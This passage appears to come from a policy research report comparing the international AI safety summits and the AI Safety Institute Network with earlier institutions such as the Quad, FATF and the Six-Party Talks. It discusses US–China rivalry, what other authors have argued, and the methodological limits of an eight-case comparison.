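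The rivalry between the United States and China could hold some groups together and break others. Shared concern about China revived the Quad, and it has helped the American supply-chain group Pax Silica grow to 24 signatories. If a forum includes both powers, either can stop it during an unrelated dispute, which was also the weakness of the Six-Party Talks. But a forum without China has little influence over Chinese developers, just as the Contadora governments had little influence over the United States.

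Rivalry can also divide technical work. In July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. If it and the Network develop incompatible methods, each side will have little reason to trust the other's results. Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that a summit series that relied heavily on the Network might discourage China and other non-members from taking part. Any plan to bring the summits and the institutes closer together carries this risk.

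### How other authors compare AI with earlier institutions

Published comparisons mostly use permanent institutions as models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, lists precedents including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and financial standard-setters. A volume from Microsoft covers the first three, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and financial bodies including FATF. All of these bodies still exist. They are good sources of design ideas, but studying only survivors cannot show which of their features the failed bodies lacked.

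Belfield describes five phases through which a temporary arrangement might become permanent. Governments would run their first evaluations of advanced models, develop the Network, agree on safeguards through the summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. He expects the existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards, which is close to Haas's idea of spillover. Governments have made progress on the first two phases, but the summits have not produced agreed safeguards. Belfield expected a summit every six to twelve months, but the gaps between them have grown longer.

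His plan does include an incentive that today's AI groups lack. Countries would have to meet the new agency's standards before they could import the most advanced chips. The governments that control the chips would first have to agree.

Velasco and colleagues are less confident that momentum will sustain a group. After comparing the AI summits with the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences, they conclude that keeping governments committed will matter more than any particular design. The Quad's lapse and later revival support this conclusion. They also think that informal support gets harder to provide as more participants join.

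Observers also disagree about how institutionalized the summits already are. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a shift from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". A year later, Velasco and colleagues still described governance as informal and agendas as set by the host. Both descriptions can be true if the first refers mainly to regular meetings and the second to staff and rules.

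Sources also disagree about what was worth preserving from Bletchley. Soon after the summit, Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested that the relationships formed there might matter as much as the commitments, since many of the ministers, diplomats and company leaders were meeting for the first time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the Network as arguably the main concrete result of international coordination. Personal relationships can be reused, but ministers change jobs, so the Network looks more durable. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, though, the Network's founding statement set no specific goals or ways of working together, so members had to work these out later.

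### The limits of eight cases

These comparisons can rule out some simple explanations, but they cannot establish what makes a group last. Even if each of the six conditions is treated as either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, but only six of the eight groups have an outcome to explain. FATF had both paid staff and a host, so its history cannot show which mattered more. The United States belonged to six of the groups, so one change in American policy could have affected several of them.

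The choice of cases also affects the result. These groups are well known, and their outcomes were known before anyone filled in the table, so it is easy to remember a quarrel as serious because the group later collapsed, or as minor because it survived. Changing one mark can matter too. If Mali counts as a member of Takuba, Takuba's mark for agreement changes from "met" to "not met", and agreement appears to explain the outcomes better.

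A stricter test would give another researcher only documents from before each group's fate was clear and ask them to mark the groups again. This is possible for the AI groups because nobody yet knows how they will end. The summit series could also provide a direct test of the link between staff and authority. If it gained the power to check whether governments and companies kept their promises while still having no permanent staff or host organisation, the lesson drawn here from FATF would be wrong.
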